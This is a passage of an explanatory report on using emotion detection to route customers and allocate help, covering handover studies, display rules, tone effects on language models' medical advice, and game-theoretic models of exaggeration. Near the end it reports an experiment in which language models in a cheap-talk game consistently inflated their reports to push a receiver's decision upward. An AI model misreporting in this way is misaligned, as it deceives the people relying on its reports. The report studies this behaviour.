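The researchers analysed 11,069 chats that began with the agent. The frustration monitor triggered a handover in 954 (about 9 per cent). The chats handed over for frustration took about 41 per cent longer than similar chats that a human had handled throughout, and customers rated them 0.9 points lower out of 5. Customers were also 6 percentage points more likely to come back about the same problem within a week. When the agent handed over because a request was too difficult for it, ratings and repeat contacts were about the same as in the human chats.

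Workers also put slightly less effort into chats they took over because the customer was frustrated. They sent about 9 messages per chat, compared with 10 when the problem was technical. They volunteered an explanation, followed up or were otherwise proactive in 44 per cent of these chats, compared with 58 per cent of the technical ones. Their messages showed about as much empathy in both.

This does not show that handing them over was a mistake. Wang and colleagues had no comparison group of equally frustrated customers who stayed with the agent, and those customers might have fared even worse. The low ratings also partly reflect a general dislike of the agent, since chats it finished alone scored 0.86 points lower than chats with humans.

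Timing may be a bigger problem. The frustration monitor tended to act late in a chat, when the customer was already very unhappy. Workers who stepped in on their own usually did so earlier, and their chats were rated only about 0.5 points lower than human chats. The researchers suggest that workers try less hard when it already seems too late to fix a chat.

The researchers had a language model score customers' first messages for negative sentiment from 1 to 5. Customers whom the monitor later flagged as frustrated averaged 1.73, while those with technical handovers averaged 1.84. The frustrated customers had not arrived any angrier, so much of their frustration probably came from dealing with the agent. A high score later in the chat may be better evidence that the service is failing than that the customer had a lot at stake to begin with.

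Calm customers can have real problems too. In an example chat from the study, a customer paid 653 for an order and got only 598 back. The agent replied that there was no issue with the refund. A worker took over, found that a service fee was still outstanding and arranged to return the rest. The customer's messages never scored above 2 for negative sentiment, so a system relying only on sentiment, with a threshold of 3, would not have called for the worker.

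Wang and colleagues did not measure refunds, so their experiment leaves open whether upset customers got more money.

### Why companies respond to anger

Companies have their own reasons to respond to anger, such as keeping customers, and these only partly match what is at stake for the customer. In an article by the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2015) about the telecoms study, Ma advises companies that cannot help everyone to help "people on the margins", such as those who could move from a negative view of the company to a neutral one. That makes business sense, but it would put a customer with a minor problem who might change their mind ahead of one with a serious problem who will stay regardless. Anger is also an unreliable guide to who will leave, because many dissatisfied customers stop buying without complaining.

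Companies also worry about public embarrassment. In 2010, the film-maker Kevin Smith told his 1.6 million Twitter followers that Southwest Airlines had removed him from a plane for being "too fat", and the airline replied within 16 minutes. A complaint with a large audience is more dangerous to a company, whatever it is about. But managers may overestimate this danger, since Ma and colleagues found little evidence that a rise in complaints would make them go viral.

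Gunarathne and colleagues argue that putting customers with more followers first is unfair by any of the usual standards, because it does not treat customers equally, reward their contribution to the company, or put those in greatest need first. When they wrote, no airline or other company had publicly admitted doing it. Twitter's guide for businesses advised them to ask whether they would be embarrassed if their criteria for prioritizing customers became public.

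The strain on staff is different because it depends directly on how strongly customers express their feelings. According to research that Glikson and colleagues cite, customers' anger contributes to emotional exhaustion and absence from work, and it makes problems harder for employees to solve. A company could therefore reasonably send abusive customers to specially trained staff, but the strain is not a reason to serve those customers first or pay them more. Using specialists also has a drawback, since Wang and colleagues warn that workers who deal only with escalated chats may burn out.

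The company's and the customer's interests match best when anger is a sign of a failure the company can still fix. A customer whose problem a chatbot repeatedly fails to solve needs to talk to a person, and the company gains by providing one. A patient customer with the same problem needs this just as much as an angry one. A system that counted failed attempts would find both, including the patient customer whom a system that measured anger would miss.

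### What the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act regulates some of this software, depending largely on whether it uses biometric data, such as data from a person's face or voice. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, and it bans such systems in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons.

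The law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* gives examples from the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines. A call centre may not use webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' emotions, but the ban does not stop it from using voice recognition to track its customers' emotions. The ban also does not cover systems that infer emotions from written text without biometric data.

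Companies must still tell people when they use voice systems aimed at customers, a requirement that has applied since 2 August 2026. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, says they must do so by the time a person first encounters the system, and that emotion recognition systems outside the ban count as high-risk. Most of the Act's further duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from the same date. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics among the fields the delay affects.

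Because the definition requires biometric data, software that analyses only the words of a chat also falls outside the high-risk category for emotion recognition and the duty to tell people it is being used. A company that analyses both calls and chats for anger therefore has to tell callers, but the emotion recognition rules don't require it to tell chat users. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* explains that people must still be able to know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

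## Who can show strong feeling, and who is believed?

Some customers are patient because the problem hardly bothers them, while others mind a great deal but don't show it. A system that measures anger cannot tell them apart. Even when people do show their feelings, listeners take some of them more seriously than others. People who hide their distress need an easier way to report it. Those who show it also need a fairer listener if they aren't being taken seriously.

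### The same feeling at half the volume

A simple equation describes the inequality in showing:

shown = *a* + *b* × felt

Here "felt" is felt intensity and "shown" is expressed intensity, both in points. *a* is how much a person shows when they feel nothing in particular; some people, for example, put exclamation marks in every message. *b* is how much more they show for each extra point of feeling.

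Suppose two users both feel an intensity of 6, and *a* is 0 for both. If *b* is 1 for the more expressive user and 0.5 for the more reserved one, the first shows 6 and the second shows 3. A system that ranks users by shown intensity will put the expressive user first, although both feel the same. If it brings in a human whenever shown intensity is at least 4, the expressive user gets help at a felt intensity of 4, but the reserved user doesn't get it until 8.

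Emotional reserve can also change a shared decision. In the example of the five flatmates, three people would each gain 1 from later quiet hours and two early risers would each lose 3. If both early risers show only half of what they feel, the assistant will record losses of 1.5 each. The total is then 1 + 1 + 1 − 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, although the change would actually leave the flat worse off by 3. If the early risers showed any less, the total would be positive and the change would go through.

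How much feeling people show depends partly on their culture, gender and position in a hierarchy. This means *b* doesn't vary at random, and some groups may consistently lose out from these mistakes.

### What people learn to show

Display rules are what psychologists call the norms about which emotions to show and to whom. *Mapping expressive differences around the world* (Matsumoto et al., 2008) surveyed more than 5,000 people in 32 countries about their display rules. In every country, people favoured showing more emotion to members of their own group than to outsiders. Individualist and collectivist cultures differed in how much expression they approved of overall and in their rules for particular emotions. *Cultural display rules*, from Maricopa Community Colleges, summarizes related research in which people from collectivist cultures were more likely to suppress an emotional reaction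 while they worked out how to respond appropriately.

The same text describes a 1990 comparison in which Americans considered negative emotions more acceptable in close relationships, while Japanese participants considered them more appropriate with outsiders or people of lower status. A person's *b* can therefore change with the listener. Display rules also differ among ethnic groups within the United States, so a system could not correct for culture just by looking up a user's country.

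Asking people for a number doesn't entirely avoid the problem. Some people choose the ends of a rating scale more readily than others, whatever the question, and survey researchers have found that this tendency differs, on average, between countries. When a hospital asks patients to mark their pain on a line, two people in equal pain may make their marks some distance apart.

The evidence that women show more emotion than men is clearer than the evidence that they feel more. In two studies reported in *Sex Differences in Emotion*, Kring and Gordon (1998) showed emotional films to undergraduates. The women were more expressive than the men but did not report stronger feelings, which suggests that *b* was higher for the women on average. Chentsova Dutton and Tsai (2007) call these findings an exception, because women in other studies reported more frequent and more intense emotions than men.

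Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers ask about emotion. Barrett notes in *Stereotypes of emotion in men and women* that women describe themselves as more emotional when asked how they typically feel, or how they have felt over the past two weeks. The difference rarely appears when people report their feelings as they happen. People may be filling gaps in their memory with what they believe about men and women. That can't explain all the findings, though, since some of the studies Chentsova Dutton and Tsai cite did not rely on memory.

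Differences in how much people show their feelings also depend on the emotion and the situation. Fischer and LaFrance (2015) conclude in *What drives the smile and the tear* that women cry and smile more than men. But when people imagine reacting to upsetting events, men report more anger and contempt. The difference in crying is smallest when a loved one dies and largest in conflicts. Fischer and LaFrance suggest that intense emotions can override the usual norms. If so, a straight-line equation is too simple, and people's displays would be most alike when their feelings are strongest. That would make expressed intensity a fairer guide in a bereavement than in an ordinary dispute about a bill.

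They also suggest that women may cry in a conflict even when mainly angry, because women see the conflict more in terms of powerlessness. They did not test this directly. If this is true, software designed to detect anger would miss some women who are as angry as the men it flags.

### Feeling more and showing less

A person's rank in a hierarchy can have opposite effects on how strongly they feel and how strongly they express it. *How hierarchy shapes our emotional lives* (Van Kleef and Lange, 2020), a review of research on power and status, found that lower-ranking people generally feel more negative emotion but adjust what they show to the situation, while higher-ranking people express their feelings more freely.

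*Anger at work* (Porat and Paluck, 2024) cites an analysis by Sloan of 320 incidents of anger in American workplaces. High-status workers reported feeling less anger than low-status workers but were three times as likely to report showing it. Suppose a cleaner who feels 8 and has a *b* of 0.3 is in a queue with a director who feels 4 and has a *b* of 0.9. The cleaner shows 2.4 and the director shows 3.6, so a system that goes by expressed intensity will help the director first. Unlike the two users in the earlier example, who should have tied, the cleaner should have come first.

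In an experiment reported in *Powerless people don't yell but tell*, Petkanopoulou, Rodriguez-Bailón and colleagues (2019) asked 289 students at a Spanish university to imagine that someone had driven into their parked car and shown no intention of apologizing or paying. The driver was the student's boss, employee or equal, depending on the version. Students with little power over the driver were less inclined to show their anger directly and more inclined to share it with other people. Worry about the social consequences helped explain their restraint.

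People may not behave as they imagine they would when angry, so the researchers also made participants angry in a laboratory and gave them a chance to express it. Those with less power again expressed less anger directly. In a third study, powerless participants expected that showing their anger would make the other person more angry than afraid. Powerful participants expected to cause more fear than anger, whether they expressed their anger directly or indirectly.

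Petkanopoulou and colleagues cite a conflicting study, in which the powerless members of a group discussion both felt and expressed more anger than the powerful ones. The effect may be weaker when people can express anger without much risk.

If employees complain about their manager only to each other, an assistant that reads only their messages to the manager will wrongly treat them as content. People might be franker with a chatbot that has no power over them. But a tenant who writes to a landlord's assistant knows that the landlord may read the message, so the tenant has much the same reason to be careful as when writing to the landlord directly.

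People also differ in how they express feeling for reasons that have less to do with rank. Some habitually suppress their emotions. People with alexithymia have difficulty identifying and describing their own feelings, so they may not answer accurately even when asked directly how much they mind. Some autistic people show emotion in ways that non-autistic people misread. Someone writing in a second language may know the word "bad" but not "unbearable", or may use a phrase that sounds harsher than they intended. A chatbot that helps draft the message might reduce this language difficulty.

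### Does anger cost women more?

A listener may believe one person more than another even when both show the same amount of feeling. Suppose the reserved user from the earlier example feels 6 and shows 3, and the listener halves that because the user has a reputation for exaggerating. The listener credits the user with 1.5, a quarter of what they feel. The two reductions multiply, so modest ones can together produce a large error.

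The best-known evidence that people judge emotion unequally concerns angry women. *Can an angry woman get ahead?* (Brescoll and Uhlmann, 2008) reports three studies of how people judge professionals who express emotion. Evaluators gave higher status to men who expressed anger than to men who expressed sadness. Both male and female evaluators gave angry women lower status than angry men. A female chief executive lost status by expressing anger, just as a female trainee did.

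Brescoll and Uhlmann also found that people attributed a woman's emotional reaction to her character and a man's to his circumstances. If someone is angry because they are an angry person, their anger is weak evidence of what has happened to them. A listener who thinks this way would discount a woman's complaint even if they agreed that she was furious.

Porat and Paluck re-examined these claims in four experiments with 3,852 participants in the United States. They used scenarios and measures similar to those in the earlier research, but with much larger samples, and registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. Participants read about a worker called Amanda or John, who expressed anger, sadness or, in one experiment, no particular emotion. They then rated how much status, power, independence and respect the worker deserved.

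| Situation | Status given to the angry worker | Difference between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague opens a laptop in a meeting, against the rules | Lower than for a sad worker | None found |
| The same meeting, with an unemotional worker added | Lower than for a sad or an unemotional worker | None found |
| A colleague's personal errand loses the firm a client | No clear difference from a sad worker | None found |
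| Bad traffic loses the firm a client | Lower than for a sad worker | Angry men rated lowest |

In the first experiment, the angry worker scored 5.6 out of 11 and the sad worker 6.4. People could have been penalizing the angry worker or rewarding the sad one. The second experiment added an unemotional worker, who received about as much status as the sad one, so the difference came from a penalty for anger.

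Porat and Paluck did not replicate the earlier finding that women face an extra penalty for showing anger. In their traffic experiment, angry men scored 5.9 and angry women 6.5. If gender made no difference to the effect of anger, a result this strong would occur about 3 per cent of the time, but they had set a threshold of 0.4 per cent for that experiment to allow for the number of comparisons they were making. It is therefore safer to conclude that they found no extra penalty for women than that men are penalised more.

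Porat and Paluck point out that the original findings came from small samples, and that some unpublished studies had also failed to reproduce them. They cite later work by McCormick-Huhn and Shields in which angry white women received more status than angry white men. By contrast, PsyPost's *Women face backlash when expressing anger about gender inequality* reports two studies, with 481 participants in total, about a fictional woman running for office. The candidate was a woman in every version, so these studies can show that anger hurt her but not whether it would have hurt a man less.

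Two of Porat and Paluck's experiments partly supported one finding from the older research. Participants assumed that an angry worker already had higher status than a sad one, but they did not think the angry worker deserved more. Anger may therefore make someone seem important without convincing others that they are right.

Anger carried no penalty in the errand experiment, where the angry worker had a colleague to blame for a serious loss. Participants did not find the anger more inappropriate than sadness. In a separate set of questions, participants rated anger as a better sign than sadness that someone had broken a social norm. People seem to take anger more seriously when they can see what caused it. A user who is furious but explains nothing may therefore be taken less seriously than an equally furious user who describes the problem.

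None of these experiments measured belief directly. Participants rated what a worker deserved, and someone can think an angry colleague deserves less respect while still believing everything the colleague says. The workers were also fictional, and participants learned of only one outburst. Reactions may differ when people know the person and have seen them angry before.

### Tears, faces and rank

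The credit people receive depends on which emotion they show. Fischer and LaFrance describe a study in which people judged men who cried at work more harshly than women who cried in the same situation. They also report that when a face mixes anger and sadness, observers tend to see more anger if the face is male and more sadness if it is female. In *Is Emotion Perception Altered by Gaze Direction, Gender Appearance, and Gender Identity?*, Van der Wel and colleagues (2024) found that people saw transgender men's faces as angrier and less fearful than other men's faces, and the opposite for women's faces. Emotion AI, software that infers emotions from text, voices or faces, often learns from examples labelled by people. If the labels contain these biases, the software is likely to reproduce them.

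Power affects whether people's feelings are taken seriously, as well as whether they show them. Petkanopoulou and colleagues cite negotiation studies in which anger from a more powerful person frightened the other side into making concessions. When the angry person had less power, the other side either ignored the anger or got angry in return. The employee who kept quiet about the damaged car may therefore have judged the situation correctly. Encouraging less powerful people to speak more forcefully would not help them much unless listeners also responded differently.

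A customer's tone can also help or hurt depending on who reads the message. The Israeli and Singaporean students who handled the same bank complaint reacted to anger in opposite ways. An AI system could at least apply one standard to everyone, if it interprets tone consistently.

### What language models make of tone

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether tone and formatting change the medical advice that language models give. They took 61 cancer-patient messages, created with the help of another model, and 147 health questions from Reddit, and rewrote each in nine ways while trying to keep the medical facts the same. Some versions used dramatic or uncertain language, while others had typos, extra spaces, exclamation marks or all capitals. Four models then advised whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test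 or something similar.

Dramatic language had the largest effect. It changed models' advice about managing at home about 13 percentage points more often than repeating the question did. It also increased the rate at which models wrongly told people to manage at home by about 6 points, while exclamation marks alone increased it by about 3. The patients who sounded most worried were therefore more likely to be wrongly told to manage at home.

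The researchers chose the rewrites partly to imitate groups of patients who might be at a disadvantage. Typing errors and extra spaces represented people who are less used to technology or have limited English. The extra spaces led to about 7 per cent more errors for women than for men. Gaps remained when the researchers removed all mention of gender and grouped the messages by the gender the model guessed. A patient who leaves out their gender may therefore still be treated according to the model's guess. The researchers cite other work in which language models associated African American English with racial stereotypes, so dialect can have a similar effect.

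The study also suggests that automatic sentiment scores can be unreliable. The researchers scored every version of the messages, with lower numbers meaning more negative. Putting the cancer messages entirely in lower case, without changing any words, moved their average from −0.74 to −0.94. Making them more dramatic instead raised the average to −0.63. In the Reddit posts, lower case made hardly any difference. Such software could rate a customer who never uses capitals as more upset than one who is trying hard to sound upset.

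Gourabathina and colleagues say that their results show brittle behaviour rather than a reliable effect in one direction, and they warn against concluding that models disadvantage emotional patients. A later study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), supports this warning. It compared five models with ten physicians and found that most of the models tended to recommend too much care, and that changes to the wording often made this worse.

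The 2026 study changed the tone only slightly, adding a few words such as "really" or "very", with no capitals, to make the more emotional version. Yet the accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, fell by about 10 percentage points. It had started at 91.7 per cent, slightly above the physicians' 90.5 per cent. Qwen2.5-32B lost about 16 points. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, never lost more than 4 points, but it was the least accurate to begin with.

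Changing "my arms hurt" to "my arms really hurt" could describe a different symptom and so justify different advice. The researchers therefore looked only at cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after the rewrite. Averaged over changes of tone and gender, the physicians' accuracy in these cases changed by less than 1 point, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13. This restriction addresses most of the concern, though two messages can differ in medically relevant ways and still lead to the same yes-or-no recommendation. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) also found that changes in gender and style affected models' treatment advice more than clinicians'.

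Newer models have overtaken all of those in these studies and may be more consistent. Language models also wrote the emotional versions, so real patients might express distress differently. But the pattern shows that software can treat people unequally without favouring or disfavouring emotion. If a model answers plainly written messages accurately and emotional ones erratically, people who write emotionally get worse advice on average, even if the errors go in both directions.

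### Comparing people with their usual selves

People differ in how openly they show feeling, so an AI system could compare each person with their own usual level. A friend does something similar by taking a stoic person seriously when they say their knee is "a bit sore".

Suppose the two users who both feel 6 but show 6 and 3 usually feel 4, give or take about 2 points. The expressive user then usually shows 4 and the reserved user 2. Subtracting these usual levels from today's gives 2 and 1, which narrows the gap from 3 points to 1 but still leaves the expressive user ahead. Subtraction removes differences in *a*, the amount people show when they feel nothing, but not differences in *b*, how much more they show for each extra point of feeling.

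To remove *b* as well, the system has to divide by how much each person's messages usually vary. The expressive user's vary by about 2 points and the reserved user's by about 1, so both now score 1. In general:

(shown today − usually shown) ÷ usual variation in shown = (felt today − usually felt) ÷ usual variation in felt

Both *a* and *b* have disappeared from the right-hand side, as long as they stay constant for each person and *b* is above zero. Unfortunately, differences in how strongly people usually feel have disappeared too.

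Suppose two other users show exactly what they feel. The first has a hard life and usually feels 8, as they do today. The second has an easy life and usually feels 2, but feels 4 today because a delivery is late. If both people's feelings usually vary by 2 points, their corrected scores are 0 and 1. The system would therefore help the second person first, although the first feels twice as strongly, whereas the uncorrected scores would have put them in the right order.

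Dividing by usual variation can also make a mild irritation score higher than a much more upsetting setback. An irritation of half a point would score 2 for someone whose feelings usually vary by a quarter of a point, while a setback of 3 points would score only 1 for someone whose feelings usually vary by 3 points.

More messages would not solve this, because the same messages fit different explanations. A person who always shows feeling at level 3 might feel 6 and show half of it, or feel 3 and show all of it. Adjusting for whole groups has the same weakness. If tenants in damp flats complain more strongly than tenants in dry ones, adjusting both groups to the same average would remove the evidence of damp. To tell reserve from contentment, a system needs information from outside the messages, such as the temperature in a flat or the number of failed repairs.

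A user's usual level of expressed feeling can also be misleading because people write differently to different readers. Someone's messages to close friends may be a poor guide to how they would write to a landlord. New users have no history, and someone who has got used to bad conditions may have a history of calm messages. The system would also have to keep a record of each user's emotional ups and downs, which many people would not want a landlord or an employer to hold.

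Comparing a message with the writer's usual tone is more useful for noticing a change in one person than for ranking several people. If a tenant who normally writes cheerful notes sends a terse one, an assistant could ask whether something is wrong. But it should not take an unchanged tone as a sign that all is well, because a tenant who has sounded miserable all winter may have had no heating during that time.

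## Can expressed feeling be trusted once it is rewarded?

Habit, culture and rank affect how much feeling people show even when they have nothing to gain by it, and a reward gives them another reason to show more. Under sentiment-based escalation, an angry message brings a human to the chat sooner. Once customers learn this, someone who is mildly annoyed may decide to sound furious. Even software that measured tone perfectly could then be a poor guide to how customers feel.

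### What a free message can convey

Cheap talk consists of messages that take no effort to send and cannot be checked. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that such messages can carry information even when the sender wants something from the receiver, but only in broad categories.

Suppose a tenant reports a fault to an assistant that decides how much help to send. The tenant's stakes are a number between 0 and 1, every value is equally likely, and only the tenant knows the true one. The assistant's ideal amount of help equals the stakes, and the tenant's ideal is slightly higher, by an amount *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the help sent and its ideal, so large gaps count far more than small ones.

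If *b* is 0.1 and the assistant believes every report, a tenant with stakes of 0.5 will report 0.6. The assistant could learn to subtract 0.1, but the tenant would then report 0.7. This would continue until reports piled up at the top of the scale, so exact reports cannot last.

Vaguer ones can. Suppose tenants use only two messages, "mild" for stakes below some cut-point *t* and "strong" for stakes above it. An assistant that receives "mild" knows only that the stakes lie between 0 and *t*, so its best response is the midpoint, *t*/2. Its best response to "strong" is (1 + *t*)/2. A tenant whose stakes are exactly *t* must be indifferent between the two messages, because otherwise tenants just to one side of the cut-point would switch. The help this tenant wants, *t* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two responses:

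*t* + *b* = ½ × [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2] = *t*/2 + 1/4

*t* = 1/2 − 2*b*

When *b* is 0.1, the cut-point is 0.3. Saying "mild" brings help of 0.15 and saying "strong" brings 0.65. A tenant with stakes of 0.2 would like 0.3, which is much closer to 0.15 than to 0.65. This tenant has no reason to exaggerate, but only because saying "strong" would bring far too much help.

When *b* reaches 1/4, the cut-point falls to 0. Every tenant then says "strong", and the word tells the assistant nothing.

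More messages are possible when the two sides want more similar things. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) give the general rule for this version of the game in *Truthful AI Advisors*. *N* different messages are possible only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1, and each message covers a range of stakes 4*b* wider than the one below it.

| Extra help the sender wants (*b*) | Most messages that can survive | Stakes covered by the strongest message |
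|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.74 to 1 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.51 to 1 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.35 to 1 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 to 1 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, which tells the receiver nothing | 0 to 1 |

The strongest message always covers the widest range of stakes, which makes urgent cases the hardest to sort. When *b* is 0.04, the assistant can tell stakes of 0.1 from stakes of 0.3, but it can't tell 0.55 from 1.

Tenants also suffer from their own exaggeration. With two messages and a *b* of 0.1, the assistant's average loss is about 0.03, and the tenant's is about 0.04. If all tenants told the exact truth and the assistant believed them, the assistant would lose nothing and each tenant would lose only 0.01. Tenants would therefore be better off, on average, if they could commit to telling the truth. They can't, because any tenant the assistant believes can do even better by exaggerating a little.

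Even the two-message outcome is not guaranteed. If the assistant ignores messages, tenants have no reason to choose them carefully, and if they choose them carelessly, the assistant is right to ignore them.

### When users compete

The tenant shows some restraint because too much help would be unwelcome, but nobody in a queue feels that being served first would be excessive. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on this model mentions a similar case, in which a firm asks job applicants how good they are and they all say they are good.

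The five flatmates have the same problem. Suppose the assistant asks each of them to rate, from 0 to 10, how much they would gain or lose from later quiet hours, and approves the change if the gains add up to more than the losses. Honest ratings again add up to −3, so the rule stays as it is. But if one late riser says 10 instead of 1, the total becomes +6 and the change goes through. An early riser can reverse that by also saying 10, which brings the total to −1. A second late riser can then do the same to get the change approved again. Once everyone says 10, the total is 10 + 10 + 10 − 10 − 10 = +10, and the change goes through.

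The change passes, as it did when the flatmates voted 3 to 2. The assistant asked for ratings to protect the two people who had more to lose, but now that everyone gives the maximum, the ratings work just like votes. No flatmate can stop this alone, because whatever the others report, giving the maximum never hurts a person's chances of getting their way and sometimes helps.

Score voting, in which people rate each option on a fixed scale and the highest total wins, creates the same incentive to exaggerate. With two options, voters have the most influence if they give one the top score and the other the bottom score. With more options, a voter may give a close second choice a very low score to keep it from beating their favourite. Limited budgets of points and quadratic voting are meant to remove this incentive by making voters give up something to rate an option strongly.

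### A firm that rewards anger

Sounding furious takes more effort than choosing 10 on a scale, and some people find it easier than others. *When Emotion AI Meets Strategic Users* (Yu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) includes this effort in a model of a firm that uses emotion AI to decide how much help each customer gets. Yu's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms and User Behaviors* (2023), gives an earlier version of the model with full workings.

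In Yu's model, each customer has two traits the firm cannot see. Natural intensity is how much negative emotion the customer would show if nothing depended on it. Gaming ability is how easily the customer can show more than that. The firm wants to match its help to natural intensity, and its loss is the square of any mismatch.

The firm moves first and announces a rule:

help = fixed amount + *β* × detected emotion

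The weight *β* is how much extra help each extra point of emotion brings. The detector's reading is the emotion the customer shows plus some random error. Customers know the rule and choose how much emotion to show, weighing the extra help against the effort. Their best choice is:

emotion shown = natural intensity + *m* × *β* × gaming ability

Here *m* is half of what a unit of help is worth to the customer. Customers therefore exaggerate more when help is worth more to them, when the firm gives emotion more weight, and when they are better at exaggerating.

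Suppose *m* is 1. One customer has a natural intensity of 5 and a gaming ability of 0.5, while another has a natural intensity of 4 and a gaming ability of 2. If *β* is 1, they show intensities of 5.5 and 6, so the firm gives more help to the second customer, whose natural intensity is lower. If the firm relies less on expressed emotion and *β* falls to 0.5, they show 5.25 and 5. Expressed emotion is then a better guide, because it ranks the customers in the right order.

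Yu finds that the firm usually does best by giving emotion less than full weight. The exception can arise when the people with the least to complain about are the best at exaggerating. Their exaggeration narrows the gap in expressed emotion between them and everyone else, and the firm may gain by using a weight above 1 to widen it again, although this encourages everyone to exaggerate even more.

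### When using the detector pays

Anger can also harm the firm when it reaches other customers. A furious review, for example, may put them off, and a rule that rewards fury will produce more such reviews. Yu calls this harm "spillover" and assumes that it grows with the square of the emotion shown.

If complaints are private and there is no spillover, the firm always gains by giving detected emotion at least a little weight, however inaccurate the detector is and however much customers exaggerate. This is because a small weight reduces the harm from errors more than it reduces the benefit. Suppose customers' natural intensities typically differ from the average by 2 points, and the detector's errors are typically about 3.5 points. If the firm ignores the detector and helps everyone equally, its average loss is 4. If nobody exaggerates and the firm gives the readings a weight of 0.25, its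 average loss falls to about 3.

When anger is public, the firm may not benefit from using the detector. It is more likely to benefit if customers differ a lot in how strongly they naturally react, and less likely if they can easily exaggerate or have much to gain. If there is any spillover, the firm should ignore emotion and give everyone the same help once customers' potential gain is large enough. Rewarding anger is therefore a poor policy for social media complaints about expensive purchases.

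Rewarding expressed emotion can benefit a firm, but it usually doesn't benefit the firm's customers. The firm expects exaggeration and lowers the fixed amount of help to compensate, so customers as a group get no more help than before and have wasted their effort. Some still benefit, especially those who both react strongly and exaggerate easily. In Texas McCombs' *How Can (A)I Help You?*, Yu describes the result as a "rat race" of emotional escalation.

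If employees replaced the software, customers would exaggerate just as much, because an angry message would bring the same reward on average. Yu assumes here that employees read customers' emotions accurately but vary in how generously they respond.

### Why a worse detector can be better

In the model, society can sometimes gain when the detector becomes less accurate. To see why, suppose half of the customers have a natural intensity of 3 and half have 7. All have a gaming ability of 4, *m* is 1, and complaints are private.

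Without a detector, the firm gives everyone 5 units of help. It misses by 2 each time, for an average loss of 4, and nobody wastes any effort.

With a perfect detector, the firm's best weight is 1. Everyone then exaggerates by 4 points, so customers show 7 or 11. The firm expects this, subtracts 4 and gives each customer the right amount. Its loss is 0, but each customer has spent effort worth 4, so the total loss is the same as without the detector.

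With a noisier detector, typically off by 2 points, the firm cuts the weight to 0.5. Customers then exaggerate by only 2 points, and each loses 1 by doing so. The firm makes more mistakes, but the total loss falls.

| Policy | Firm's average loss | Customers' average wasted effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector, same help for all | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Perfect detector, weight chosen by the firm | 0 | 4 | 4 |
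| Noisy detector, weight chosen by the firm | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Perfect detector, weight limited to 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Texas McCombs suggests that noise may make the system harder to game. In Yu's version of the model, noise reduces exaggeration only by leading the firm to rely less on emotion. If the firm kept the weight at 1 with the noisy detector, customers would still exaggerate by 4 points.

The last row of the table shows that limiting the weight directly can work better than using a poor detector. Yu proves that whenever a firm finds it profitable to use emotion, it gives emotion more weight than is best for the firm and its customers together, because it does not bear the burden of the customers' effort. He therefore favours regulating how firms use emotional data, for example by letting them see only part of it, over banning the technology.

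When customers have little to gain, they exaggerate little, and society is better off with a more accurate detector than a noisier one. The firm always loses from noise when the users are customers. The published version, *When Emotion AI Meets Strategic Users*, also considers firms that monitor their employees' emotions, and finds that noise may increase the firm's profit in that case.

These results depend on the model's assumptions, the largest of which is that the right amount of help equals a customer's natural intensity. By this standard, it would be correct to give very little help to a tenant who is used to mould or has learned not to show anger to a landlord. The firm can correct the detector's average error but not an error that affects only some people, so a customer whose anger is consistently underestimated gets less help.

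Yu also considers only rules in which help rises steadily with emotion. If a system instead calls in a human above a fixed score, customers just below the threshold would have a strong reason to exaggerate, while those far below it might not bother.

### How much do people really exaggerate?

People sometimes exaggerate anger to get what they want. *Gaming Emotions in Social Interactions* (Andrade and Ho, 2009) reports three experiments on whether people misrepresent their emotions to influence someone else and whether they make money by doing so. Van Dijk (2018) reports that bargainers in this work told their opponents they were angrier than they were, apparently to get a better deal.

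But people lie much less than they could. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond) combined 90 studies of more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. In a typical experiment, someone privately observes a random outcome, such as a die roll, and the researcher pays them according to the number they report. Nobody can tell whether any one person lied, but the average report shows how much lying there was.

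*Preferences for Truth-telling* found that participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. For example, if people are paid the number they report after rolling a six-sided die, the average report would be 3.5 if everyone were honest and 6 if everyone lied to earn the most. Giving up three-quarters of the gain means an average of about 4.1. Raising the payoffs 500-fold did not remove this honesty. Further experiments in the paper found that people mainly wanted to be honest and to be seen as honest.

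Experiments on cheap talk have similar results. According to studies that Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite, people reveal less as their interests diverge from the receiver's, as theory predicts, but they often still reveal more than predicted.

An AI system cannot safely assume that people will complain as honestly as they report die rolls. A die shows a definite number, so a person who reports a different one knows it is a lie. There is no such clear line between "annoyed" and "furious", so many people who are only annoyed could probably say they are furious without feeling dishonest.

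A little exaggeration can make a ranking unreliable. Suppose 100 customers write in and 10 have a serious problem. If one in ten of the other 90 exaggerates, 9 of the 19 messages that sound serious are false alarms. Most people being honest therefore helps more with estimating how a whole group feels than with deciding whom to help first.

Exaggeration does less harm if everyone exaggerates by the same amount. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the sender in the cheap-talk game and gave them a reason to push the receiver's response upwards. Without further hints, the models tended to report the true number plus *b*. When *b* was 0.01, 99.5 per cent of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A receiver who knew this could subtract *b* to recover the true number.

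The researchers do not conclude that the models are honest. Vaguer messages would have earned the models less with a receiver who had learned to correct for the exaggeration. People also differ in how much they exaggerate, so no single correction would work for everyone.

### Signals that cost something

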